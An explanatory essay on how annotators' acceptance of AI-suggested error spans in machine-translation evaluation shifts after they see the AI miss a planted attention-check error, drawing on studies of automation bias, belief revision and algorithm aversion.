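# How Visible AI Errors Affect Annotators' Acceptance of AI-Suggested Labels

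## AI-suggested labels and how trust in them is measured

Data annotation is the labeling of text, images or other material, either to train a machine-learning model or to help researchers judge how well a system performs. Annotators traditionally labeled each item from scratch. In many projects, an AI system now fills in a label first, called an AI-suggested label ("suggestion" for short; researchers also say "pre-annotation"), and the annotator reviews it. The share of suggestions that the annotator keeps is the acceptance rate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) list training self-driving cars and detecting misinformation among the uses, and write that jobs that once took weeks can now take days.

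Annotators notice some of the AI's mistakes and may then treat its next suggestions with more suspicion. An acceptance rate only partly shows whether they do, how long the suspicion lasts, and whether it makes the finished labels better or worse.

### How an annotator reviews a suggestion

The evaluation of machine translation is a well-documented case. The annotator's job is to find error spans, stretches of translated text that are wrong, and to grade each one as minor (the style, grammar or word choice could be better) or major (the meaning has changed seriously, or the text is hard to read). Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had an AI do the first pass. Their workflow runs like this:

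1. GEMBA, a system that works by prompting the language model GPT-4, compares the source text with the translation and lists the error spans it finds, each with a severity. The annotator's screen shows them as highlights.
2. The annotator goes through the highlights. Leaving one alone keeps it. Clicking on it changes the severity, and further clicks delete it.
3. The annotator marks any error that the AI overlooked. If the translation has left something out, the mark goes on a special "missing" word.
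4. The annotator gives the translation a score from 0 to 100, with no AI suggestion for the score, and submits.

Some corrections cost more than others. Changing a severity takes a click, while moving a highlight means deleting it and drawing a new one.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) counted what professional translators do with AI-made marks in a similar workflow that also asks for the type of each error. For Chinese–English translations, the translators kept 48% of the marks unchanged, altered 23% and deleted 29%. They also added 1.7 times as many new marks as the AI had made. For English–German, they kept 48%, altered 28% and deleted 25%, and added twice as many marks as the AI had made. The Chinese–English acceptance rate is 71% if altered marks count as accepted and 48% if they don't, so anyone comparing rates first needs to define "acceptance".

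### Why teams work this way

The reasoning behind a tool that errs on the side of marking too much is that searching for errors takes up much of an annotator's time, while deleting a wrong highlight is quick. GEMBA marked 1.51 errors per segment (a segment averaged 18 words), while annotators working without AI marked 0.45. Zouhar and colleagues report that time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. This somewhat overstates the time saved, because the AI-assisted annotations contained more than three times as many marks. Time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52, or about 10%. Riley and colleagues measured time savings of 12% for one language pair and 2% for the other.

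That AI suggestions improve label quality is a separate argument from the one about speed. With AI suggestions, two independent annotators' scores correlated at 0.53, compared with 0.38 without them. Beck and colleagues warn that such agreement can overstate quality, since annotators who saw the same suggestions may share the same mistakes. Riley and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They used human annotations that a human had reviewed a second time as a stand-in for the truth, and found that annotators who started from AI marks generally came closer to it than those who started from scratch.

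### False suggestions and missed errors

An annotator can mishandle a suggestion in two opposite ways. Beck and colleagues define both with a task in which people check figures from company reports. The screen shows a table and a claim, for example that a firm's "Scope 3" emissions in 2020 were 533 according to the AI, and asks whether the claim is correct. Undercorrection is accepting a false suggestion, one that the annotator should have rejected. Overcorrection is rejecting a correct one. As rates:

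- undercorrection = false suggestions accepted ÷ all false suggestions
- overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, pushes people towards undercorrection. Algorithm aversion, a distrust of automated judgments that can grow after people see one fail, pushes them towards overcorrection. Undercorrection leaves the AI's mistakes in the data, and those mistakes can carry over to the next model if it is trained on the same data. Overcorrection discards good work and wastes the annotator's time.

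Neither rate covers missed errors, where the AI should have marked something but did not. These leave no suggestion to accept or reject, so the annotator can only find them by reading the unmarked text. A system that marks more freely produces fewer missed errors but more false suggestions.

Whether an AI marks too many or too few errors also depends on the annotators it is compared with. GEMBA marked over three times as many errors as the unaided annotators in the study by Zouhar and colleagues. Riley and colleagues used GEMBA as one of two AI systems, and their human annotators found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did on average. The comparison is loose because the studies used different texts and annotation schemes.

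Researchers who study alarms have long kept these two situations apart. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, "compliance" is how an operator responds when the alarm sounds and "reliance" is how the operator responds when it stays silent. Different factors affect the two, and they are somewhat independent of each other. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* turns the distinction into a pair of percentages: how often a screener agrees when the aid reports a target in the bag, and how often the screener agrees when it reports none. An acceptance rate for error spans is the first kind of number, since it concerns only what the AI has marked. (Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly, for whatever a person does with the AI's output, and the word has that broad sense from here on.)

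### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue against reading a falling acceptance rate as falling trust. They follow the automation researchers Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, the risks of the task and people's confidence in their own ability. For example, an annotator might keep suggestions she doubts because she is overworked, or delete suggestions from a system she thinks is good because she is confident in her own labels.

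People can agree with a model without relying on it much. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to guess whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, then showed them a model's prediction and let them revise their guess. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, the person rated their reliance on the model below 3 on a scale of 1 to 7. They had reached the same answer mostly by themselves. Similarly, the acceptance rate counts a suggested span as accepted even when the annotator would have marked it unaided.

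Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared students' rated trust in a ship-steering aid with how often each student followed its advice. The correlation was 0.45 in their first experiment, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. In the second it was 0.59 for one group and 0.67 for the other. Noise may partly explain why the correlations were not higher, since the students rated their trust only once, at the end of the session. But Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across individuals between trusting an aid and depending on it. The same analysis found that changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence. If that holds for annotation, trust could drop a good deal while acceptance stays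 fairly steady.

The simplest of the other measures is a rating, in which participants report how far they agree that they trust the system, on one item or a longer questionnaire. Ratings address the attitude directly, but people do not always act in line with the trust they report.

That gap is one reason Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used bets in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Their participants saw an AI's answer to a question along with its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment. The money gave participants a reason to think, but someone who was sure the AI was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents, so the size of the bet partly measures how well people feel they can tell whether the AI is right.

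Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured willingness to pay. Participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool that would earn them $0.50 if it drew a diagram correctly. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price (not the bid) and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to work half the time and does not mind risk should bid $0.25. The groups' average bids were close to that. Bids measure whether people would choose to use the tool at all, a choice that annotators with suggestions already on their screens seldom get to make.

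### What an acceptance rate is made of

Even as a measure of reliance, an acceptance rate mixes several things together. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *c* the acceptance rate for correct suggestions and *w* the acceptance rate for false ones. The overall acceptance rate *A* is then

A = p·c + (1 − p)·w

Beck and colleagues call *w* the undercorrection rate and 1 − *c* the overcorrection rate. If an annotator reviews 100 suggestions with *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.40, she keeps 76 of the 80 correct suggestions and 8 of the 20 false ones. She accepts 84 in all, so *A* = 0.84. Twelve of her decisions are wrong, because she keeps 8 false suggestions and rejects 4 correct ones.

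The other rows in this table use equally invented values, and show how differently *A* can come to fall.

| Situation | p | c | w | A | False suggestions kept | Correct suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 8 | 4 |
| Annotator catches more false suggestions | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 2 | 4 |
| Annotator becomes warier of everything | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 5 | 12 |
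| AI does worse, annotator behaves as before | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 16 | 3 |

Acceptance is 73% in both of the last two rows, though the annotator has changed in only one of them. The second row has a lower acceptance rate than the starting point and half as many wrong decisions. The formula for *A* leaves out missed errors, so an annotator could let all of them through without changing *A*.

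In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the steering aid gave the right turn in 28 of 32 cases. Participants followed it 72% of the time when it was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely told good advice from bad. The formula gives an *A* of about 0.72, which on its own could be mistaken for healthy caution towards an imperfect aid.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that how often a person agrees with an AI does not show whether the person was right to agree. Researchers also need to know which suggestions were correct. In 20 of the experiments, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could see whether they changed their minds. Annotators reviewing AI-suggested labels normally see the suggestion as soon as they open the item, so there is no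 record of what they would have chosen without it.

### Trust over a series of encounters

Raees and Papangelis also note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this development as a series of steps. At each step, the user has a mental model of the system, which is a set of expectations about when it is right. The user accepts or rejects the system's answer based on that model, sees what happens, and revises the model before the next step. Diachronic trust change is the change in a person's trust over such a series of encounters with the same system.

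Dhuliawala and colleagues cite psychological research in which incongruence, a mismatch between a person's mental model and their experience, creates distrust. An incongruent example is an item on which the AI's output is clearly wrong and so clashes with what the user expects. Whether the error is clear matters in annotation because annotators ordinarily have to spot errors themselves, whereas players of the betting game saw after every bet whether the AI had been right. An error that annotators overlook gives them no reason to change their view of the AI.

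The study by Zouhar and colleagues used incongruent examples as attention checks, planting faults to test whether annotators were reading carefully. The faults were hard to overlook, at least for anyone reading closely. One translation read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI's only highlight was correct, marking "He" as the wrong pronoun, but the AI missed the planted fault about squirrels. Acceptance of highlights still fell from 84% just before these items to 73% just after. If annotators' responses to highlights and to unmarked text were wholly separate, such items would have made them search the unmarked text without changing how often they accepted highlights.

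## The translation study: acceptance just before and just after an AI error

The fall from 84% to 73% comes from a study in which Zouhar and colleagues tried to make the human evaluation of machine translation cheaper. Their main results concern speed, agreement between annotators and the ranking of translation systems. One paragraph of the paper, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, covers whether the AI's mistakes affect annotators. The question came from the betting experiments of Dhuliawala and colleagues, which two of the three researchers had also worked on. The study was designed for another purpose, so how much we can conclude from the two percentages depends on the details of its design.

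### Error span annotation, with and without AI

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) invites research groups and companies to submit translation systems, and human experts rank them. The cheapest method is to ask people for a score from 0 to 100, but these scores are noisy. In the most thorough method in wide use, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark every error and classify it by type and severity, which is slow and expensive. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a method between these two. Annotators mark each error and its severity but not its type, then score the whole segment with their marks still in view.

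One of the paper's examples is the sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension". The German translation used the verb for entering data into a computer. The correct verb also takes a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans for one mistake and gave the segment 70 out of 100. It would make sense for an annotator to keep or delete such spans together.

In the AI-assisted version, GEMBA makes the first set of error marks. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, designed it to find errors without a human reference translation by giving GPT-4 a fixed prompt with three worked examples. Zouhar and colleagues used a prompt with one example, a German customer-service reply that ends with the stray English word "involvement". The example's answer lists that word as a major mistranslation, a missing mention of the account holder as a major omission, and the familiar pronoun "dir"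 as a minor error of register. GPT-4 then produces a similar list for each new translation. The annotators see the location and severity of each marked error, but not its type.

### The translators and their material

The texts came from the 2023 round of WMT. They included 13 German translations of the same English material, 12 by machines and one by a human. Each translation had 207 segments from 74 documents, a little under three segments per document, for a total of 2,691 translated segments. The annotation screen showed the segments of a document together to give annotators context.

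Zouhar and colleagues hired 21 professional translators, all native speakers of German. They ran the AI-assisted version twice, with different people each time, and asked about 30% of the annotators to redo their work two months later. They do not report how many of the 21 worked with AI suggestions, so the 84% and the 73% come from an unknown number of people.

These annotators probably knew from the start that a highlight could be wrong. The tutorial that Kocmi and colleagues wrote for the plain version includes a correct translation, "The dog ran outside", with "ran" highlighted as an error, and annotators must remove the highlight before they can begin the real task. The AI-assisted study followed the earlier set-up closely. If it kept the tutorial too, its annotators had practised rejecting a false suggestion before they saw one in the real task.

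### The squirrels

The "squirrels" sentence began as an ordinary item. The German source reads "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben", meaning that you (or they) postponed the meeting again yesterday. The translation reads "He postponed the meeting again yesterday", with the wrong pronoun highlighted. (The example runs from German to English, presumably for the benefit of readers, since the annotators worked in the other direction.)

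Then the researchers replaced "again yesterday" with the random words "squirrels are never" and left them unmarked. An attentive annotator should keep the highlight on "He", mark the garbled words as a major error and give a low score. The same annotator also saw the ungarbled version elsewhere in the shuffled order, so the researchers could compare the two responses. There were 12 of these checks per 100 segments, each with one garbled stretch.

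The researchers therefore staged the AI's failure. GPT-4 would probably have detected the gibberish about squirrels if asked, but the annotators had no way to know that. They saw the AI flag a pronoun but miss the gibberish.

The AI's visible mistake here is a missed error, whereas the 84% and the 73% concern spans that the AI marked in other documents. The check contains no false highlight, so one would expect annotators to add more marks afterwards. There is normally little to add in segments that GEMBA leaves blank. It marked nothing in 24% of segments, and annotators added nothing to nearly nine out of ten of those. Zouhar and colleagues report that deletions rose after a check, but they do not report whether additions did.

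This reaction is slightly odd, because an AI that misses obvious faults seems to mark too little, which is no reason to delete the marks it does make. It makes more sense if the annotator concludes that the AI is generally bad at the job, since then both the text it highlighted and the text it left unmarked should be checked again.

### How many annotators caught the garbled text

The change in acceptance after an error is informative only if annotators noticed it. To check this, the researchers compared each garbled segment with its original in three ways. Kocmi and colleagues had made the same comparisons for annotators working without AI, including a group using MQM.

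| | Error spans, with AI | Error spans, no AI | MQM, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the garbled part | 71% | 56% | 76% |
| Garbled version got more marks than the original | 61% | 54% | 70% |
| Garbled version got a lower score than the original | 76% | 86% | 78% |

Annotators marked the garbled part in 71% of checks with AI and 56% without it. Zouhar and colleagues take their checks as evidence that annotators were not relying too heavily on the AI. They also point out that the AI-assisted group was at a disadvantage because the screen highlighted other errors but not the garbled part.

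The comparison with 56% is weaker than it looks because the two columns seem to come from different people with different backgrounds. The figures for annotators without AI match, to the decimal, those that Kocmi and colleagues reported for the plain version, whose first run used eight bilingual annotators. When ten translators from another vendor repeated the plain version, they marked 1.00 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 for the first group, with no AI involved in either run. The MQM annotators, who had no AI either, marked 76% of the garbled parts. A gap of 15 percentage points could easily come from who did the work.

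The order is reversed for scores, where the unaided annotators were more likely to give the garbled version a lower score. Annotators with AI suggestions did, however, catch most of the planted faults without any hint from the AI.

With AI, the average number of marks rose from 2.19 on the original segments to 4.48 on the garbled ones, an increase of more than two for a single garbled stretch. Without AI, it rose by about one. The averages fit two explanations. Annotators may have marked the nonsense in several pieces, or seeing it may have made them look harder at the rest of the segment, which would be an early sign of suspicion.

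In the 29% of checks where annotators did not mark the garbled part, some presumably missed it, but not all did, because an annotator can notice nonsense and simply give a low score. If acceptance fell only in the checks where annotators marked the garbled part, the average fall in those checks would be about 15 points rather than 11.

### 84% before, 73% after

Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators accepted 84% of the AI's suggested spans in the documents directly before the checks and 73% in the documents directly after. They describe this as "a slight decrease in trust" that does not make the collaboration ineffective, and say it shows that annotators are sensitive to possible AI mistakes.

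"Slight" is a fair description of the change in acceptances, since annotators still kept nearly three quarters of the highlights, but it is less fair for rejections, which rose by about two thirds, from 16% to 27%. Nobody asked the annotators what they thought of the AI, so "trust" here can only mean reliance.

The paper also does not define what counted as accepting a span. Annotators often agreed with GEMBA that there was an error but disagreed about its severity or exact position. In about 12% of cases they changed the severity, raising it more often than lowering it. In about 13% they moved the highlight by no more than five characters, and in 23% by no more than 20, even though their guidelines said that highlights need not be exact to the character. Because annotators have to redraw a highlight to move it, simply counting the surviving highlights would classify many of these corrections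 as rejections. If a check made annotators fussier about where a highlight begins and ends, measured acceptance could fall even if they disagreed no more often about whether the translation was wrong.

A further difficulty is knowing which of the two figures is the unusual one. The paper does not give an acceptance rate for the task as a whole, but its breakdown of deletions allows a rough estimate, if every highlight that annotators did not delete counts as accepted:

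- In segments with one highlight, annotators deleted it 28% of the time, so they accepted 72%.
- In segments with two, they deleted both 15% of the time and one of them 16% of the time, so they accepted 77%.
- In segments with three, the same arithmetic gives 79%, and with four or more, about 85%.

Weighting these rates by the number of highlights gives an overall acceptance rate of roughly 78%. The 73% after a check is about five points below that average, and the 84% before a check is about six points above it. About half of the gap therefore comes from unusually high acceptance before a check, which does not fit a simple explanation in which annotators accept suggestions at their normal rate until a check lowers it.

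Average acceptance could fall between the levels just before and just after a check because acceptance drops at each check and recovers before the next. Checks were frequent, so the average includes many documents that annotators read soon after one. But the same three numbers could also arise if the documents before checks happened to have better highlights than the documents after them.

### What is missing from the two figures

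Zouhar and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendices, how many highlights, documents or annotators the 84% and the 73% are based on. They also give no confidence interval for either figure or for the difference, and no significance test. The counts would have to come from the public repository they announced for their code and data.

How much this matters depends on the size of the sample. If each percentage rests on *n* highlights, and each decision is independent of the others, the standard error of the difference is

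√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ n + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ n)

With 100 highlights on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point fall runs from about 0 to 22 points, so the fall could be close to zero. With 500 on each side, the interval runs from about 6 to 16 points.

The design suggests that the true number is nearer the second case or larger. At 12 checks per 100 segments, one pass through the 2,691 segments would contain over 300 checks, and an average document has about four highlights. If every check were in a separate document, each percentage would be based on more than 1,000 highlights. If several checks shared a document, the number would still probably be in the hundreds. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the entire fall.

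But the decisions are not independent. Annotators would accept or reject the two marks on the burrata sentence together, and highlights in one document share a translation system, a subject and an annotator. With at most 21 annotators, two or three people who reacted strongly could produce much of an 11-point fall even if the others did not change. The paper does not compare each annotator's acceptance before and after checks, which would show how many of them changed.

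Repeating the comparison on a larger scale would need little new software. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free tool for evaluating translations that includes pre-filled error spans and attention checks. The tool's dashboard already shows how often annotators pass the checks, so showing how their acceptance changes around each check would be a modest addition.

### Edits over the whole task

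To check whether automation bias grew during the task, Zouhar and colleagues also tracked how many AI highlights annotators removed, how many they kept and how many marks they added. All three stayed level from beginning to end, so the researchers found no sign of growing bias.

The level line also suggests that the checks did not each lower acceptance permanently by 11 points. If the checks were evenly spread, an annotator met one about every eight segments and had seen several by the middle of a batch of 100. Ten permanent drops of 11 points would add up to an impossible 110 points, and deletions would have climbed steeply long before then.

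If the checks caused the fall in acceptance, then acceptance must have recovered between one check and the next, perhaps within a few documents. Most of the documents directly before a check came after an earlier check. If the first check had caused a lasting fall that later checks only continued, those documents would have shown the lower rate too, and the averages before and after a check would have been nearly equal.

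The average could have stayed level even if one translator grew stricter while another grew more lenient. It also cannot show whether annotators accepted too many suggestions from the first segment onward, so the researchers then examined the attention checks.

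## What could explain the fall in acceptance

Acceptance was 84% just before the garbled items and 73% just after. The drop could be due to chance, or to worse highlights in the documents that followed the garbled items. Annotators could also have lowered their estimate of how often the AI is right, or started reading more carefully. Or they could have overreacted to seeing the AI miss something so obvious. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell them apart.

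### Chance, or different documents

An 11-point gap does not need many highlights to be statistically significant. If annotators made every decision independently, about 105 highlights on each side would be enough at the 5% level:

n = (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.73 × 0.27) × (1.96 ÷ 0.11)² ≈ 105

The study very probably had more than that. (Someone planning a new study should aim for about 215 a side. With 105, a real fall of 11 points would reach significance only about half the time.)

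But decisions about highlights in the same document resemble each other. With four highlights per document and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions, the 105 becomes about 170. Differences between annotators could matter much more. Suppose 15 people worked with AI suggestions and each person's change in acceptance counts as one observation. If those changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average would be about 5 points. An average fall of 11 points would then just miss significance, however many highlights each person reviewed. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same fall would be clearly significant.

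The study also had no control group, so nobody read the same documents in the same order without a garbled item in between. The comparison is an interrupted time series, which compares the same people's behaviour before and after an event. Random placement of the checks would help, since documents with good and bad highlights should then fall before and after a check about equally often. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the two documents are so close together and the annotators' editing stayed level over the whole task.

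The rough overall acceptance rate of 78% given earlier rests on a guess about segments with four or more highlights, where Zouhar and colleagues do not show exactly how many the annotators deleted. Leaving those segments out gives this calculation:

| Highlights in the segment | Segments, per 100 | Highlights in them | Highlights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 27.4 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 37.6 | 29.0 |
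| 3 | 10.4 | 31.2 | 24.6 |
| Total | 67.2 | 106.8 | 81.0 |

Annotators kept 81.0 of 106.8 highlights, or 76%, which makes the 84% before a check look even more like the unusual figure. But a highlight that an annotator moved counts as deleted here, and it may not in the 84% and 73% figures. If moved highlights counted as kept, the normal rate would be higher than 76%, and the 73% might be the unusual figure instead.

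With 12 checks per 100 segments, most "before" documents also follow an earlier check. If the checks lowered acceptance, then acceptance must have recovered quickly between them. The best argument for chance is that it explains the fall without assuming such a recovery.

The existing data contain a partial control, because each annotator also reviewed the ungarbled version of every check. If the garbled text caused the 11-point fall in acceptance, acceptance should be about equal just before and just after the ungarbled versions. An equal fall there would mean that the garbled text is not the cause. Zouhar and colleagues do not report this comparison, but someone could make it without collecting new annotations.

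### Revised beliefs

An annotator who sees the AI fail has a reason to think less of it. How much less depends on how much experience her opinion rests on. Suppose she expects 84% of the AI's output to be right, and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen *k* past cases. One failure adds a case without adding a success, so the standard Bayesian rule for estimating a proportion gives

new expectation = 0.84k ÷ (k + 1)

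| Weight of past cases (k) | Expectation after one failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6.6 | 73% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 100 | 83% |

For her to end up at 73%, *k* must be about 6.6. A document has about four highlights, so this would mean her opinion rests on less than two documents' worth of experience. That is believable at the start of a batch but not halfway through.

An annotator who kept count of everything would also react less to each successive check. There are about 13 highlights between checks. If she began with a *k* of 6.6, her expectation would drop by 11 points at the first check, 4 at the second and less than 1 by the seventh. Over 12 checks the average drop would be about 2 points, far less than the average of 11 that Zouhar and colleagues found.

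Belief revision can still produce an 11-point fall in two ways. Annotators might have short memories and judge the AI mostly on the last few cases. This would fit a quick recovery, since with a *k* of 6.6, half of the lost confidence returns after about eight more highlights, or two documents, if the AI performs at its usual rate. Alternatively, annotators might count one absurd mistake as many ordinary ones. For someone with 100 past cases, the missed squirrels would have to count as much as 15 ordinary failures. This could be rational, because failing to notice gibberish is stronger evidence about a system's competence than a debatable remark about word choice. Comparing the first check in each batch with the last would help distinguish these explanations, because the fall should shrink if annotators keep a running count and stay about the same if they have short memories.

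Acceptance is not the same as belief, though the reasoning so far treats it that way. An annotator who thought 84% of highlights were right, but couldn't tell which, should keep them all, because each is more likely to be right than wrong. In practice she reads each one, and her general opinion of the AI should decide only the close calls. If her estimate of the share that are right drops from 84% to 73%, the odds she gives a highlight of being right roughly halve, from about 5 to 1 to under 3 to 1. A highlight she would have thought 90% likely to be right now seems 82% likely, and she still keeps it. She switches from keeping to deleting only those she would have put between 50% and about 66%. Acceptance falls by 11 points only if about 11% of all highlights are in that range.

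*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured both belief and reliance in an experiment with 377 people in the United States. A DGP is a data-generating process, here the hidden way in which an AI arrives at its advice. Participants saw 160 photographs of faces. For each face, they gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI judged the person "more likely" to be over or under 21, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

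Kovach and colleagues told a random half of the participants how accurate the AI was, which was about 76% overall. Those participants rated its "over 21" verdicts as 6 points more accurate than the others did, but both groups left 79% of their answers unchanged. People who believed the AI was 11 points more accurate gave its advice only about 0.04 more weight, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and the average was 0.34. Participants rated the AI's accuracy only once, after the last photograph, so noise in those ratings may hide a stronger link. Still, if annotators behave similarly, their estimate of the AI's accuracy would have to fall by much more than 11 points to lower acceptance by 11 points.

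### Closer checking

Annotators may instead have realised that they needed to stop skimming. Someone who has been leaving most highlights alone might come across "squirrels are never", see that the AI did not catch it, and read the next document properly. She would then find and delete more wrong highlights. This would improve the labels, and it could happen without much change in her attitude towards the AI.

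Closer checking should lower acceptance of false suggestions (*w* in the earlier formula) and leave acceptance of correct ones (*c*) about the same. The fall it can explain is therefore limited by how many false suggestions annotators were accepting before. For closer checking alone to explain the whole fall, at least 11 of the 84 highlights that annotators originally accepted out of every 100 (13%) must have been false, even if annotators later caught every false one. If they caught only half, 22 of the 84 must have been false.

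The tool marks over three times as many errors as unaided annotators do, so many of its highlights may be doubtful, and annotators may have been right to delete more of them. But Zouhar and colleagues had no independent judgment of which highlights were correct, so nobody can tell from the published figures whether the extra deletions removed correct highlights or incorrect ones.

Annotators may also have accepted fewer labels because they suspected that the garbled text was a test of their attention. Machine translation systems rarely put random words about squirrels into a sentence about a meeting, so a professional translator could easily recognise the test. She would then have good reason to be careful for the next few documents, whatever she thought of the AI. If so, an ordinary AI mistake might have little effect on acceptance, because it would not make annotators think they were being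 watched.

Reading times could help distinguish closer checking from mere willingness to delete highlights. Deleting highlights takes time, so the best segments to compare are the 24% in which the AI marked nothing. An annotator who is reading more carefully should spend longer on those and add more highlights of her own. However, the time spent on a segment typically differed from the annotator's own average by 32 seconds, and the average segment took 52 seconds. Detecting a slowdown of 5 seconds would therefore take at least 500 segments without AI highlights on each side of the comparison. One pass through the material probably has about 200, so the existing data might not settle the question.

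### General distrust of algorithms

People may also hold a mistake against a machine more than against a person. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with the same basic design.

In Study 1, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's success relative to classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the same outcome. Before any money was at stake, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true result for each. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

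Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for all of the next ten applicants. They earned $1 for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Study 3b repeated this design online with 1,036 people, who guessed where American states ranked by number of airline passengers and had one paid prediction instead of ten.

Dietvorst and colleagues show the choices as a bar chart. Two online teaching texts, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, reanalyse the public data and give the exact counts:

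| What participants saw first | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own predictions and the results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's predictions and the results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model perform lowered the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in Study 1 and 14 in Study 3b. Seeing their own mistakes did not turn participants away from their own predictions, although their errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. In the groups that saw both their own and the model's performance, 83% of participants had seen the model do better.

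Much of the fall in acceptance could be ordinary belief revision, because participants began with expectations that were far too high, and seeing the model perform brought them closer to the facts. In Study 3b, participants who hadn't seen the model perform thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen it guessed 15. It got 6. In Study 1, the corresponding estimates of how often the model came within five percentiles were 47% and 28%, and the actual rate, judging by the bonuses, was about 18%.

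Belief revision does not explain why participants chose their own predictions over the model's. Study 1 participants who had seen both sets of predictions estimated, on average, that the model came within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they did 32% of the time, yet more than three quarters of them chose their own. They gave these estimates after choosing, and an average can hide a lot of variation, but many people seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would rely on it. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that seeing the model perform reduced people's willingness to use it by more than their loss of confidence could explain.

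This is hard to apply to annotators. Everyone who watched the model saw it make mistakes, so the experiments compare an unfamiliar model with a familiar, imperfect one, whereas the translators had been reviewing the AI's highlights all along. Participants also had to choose whether to use the model for a whole set of predictions. An annotator who loses trust in the AI can still keep each highlight she agrees with, so distrust would probably lower her acceptance rate less.

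In a later experiment, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020, *Watch Me Improve*) asked 452 people to estimate the number of calls to a call centre, with advice from either "prediction software" or an "industry expert". They measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. People who had never seen the software perform moved 75% of the way, so they had no general aversion to it. After eight practice rounds in which the software was off by about 5%, people moved only 40%. With the human expert, people moved 58% without the practice rounds and 64% after them. The difference between software and expert after practice was only marginally significant.

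Berger and colleagues also tested a version of the software whose errors shrank from 12% to under 5% over the practice rounds. People moved 64% of the way towards its advice, although its errors had been slightly larger on average. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) similarly found that people avoid algorithms that err because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. The translators had no sign that the AI learned from their corrections. If they reasoned this way, they should have stayed wary for the rest of the task, but their acceptance had apparently recovered by the next check.

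Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, came closer to the translators' situation by following people over ten rounds. Their 87 participants forecast river levels to decide how high to stack sandbags, using identical advice attributed to either "an algorithm" or "an expert". The first advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. All later advice was good. The researchers expected the algorithm to lose more influence than the expert after the bad advice, but it did not. Between the second and tenth rounds, the algorithm's influence grew more than the expert's.

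With only 87 people, that first result is weak evidence of no difference. The estimated gap between the two groups was 0.007 on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.28. The experiment does show that a costly early error doesn't always lead to lasting rejection.

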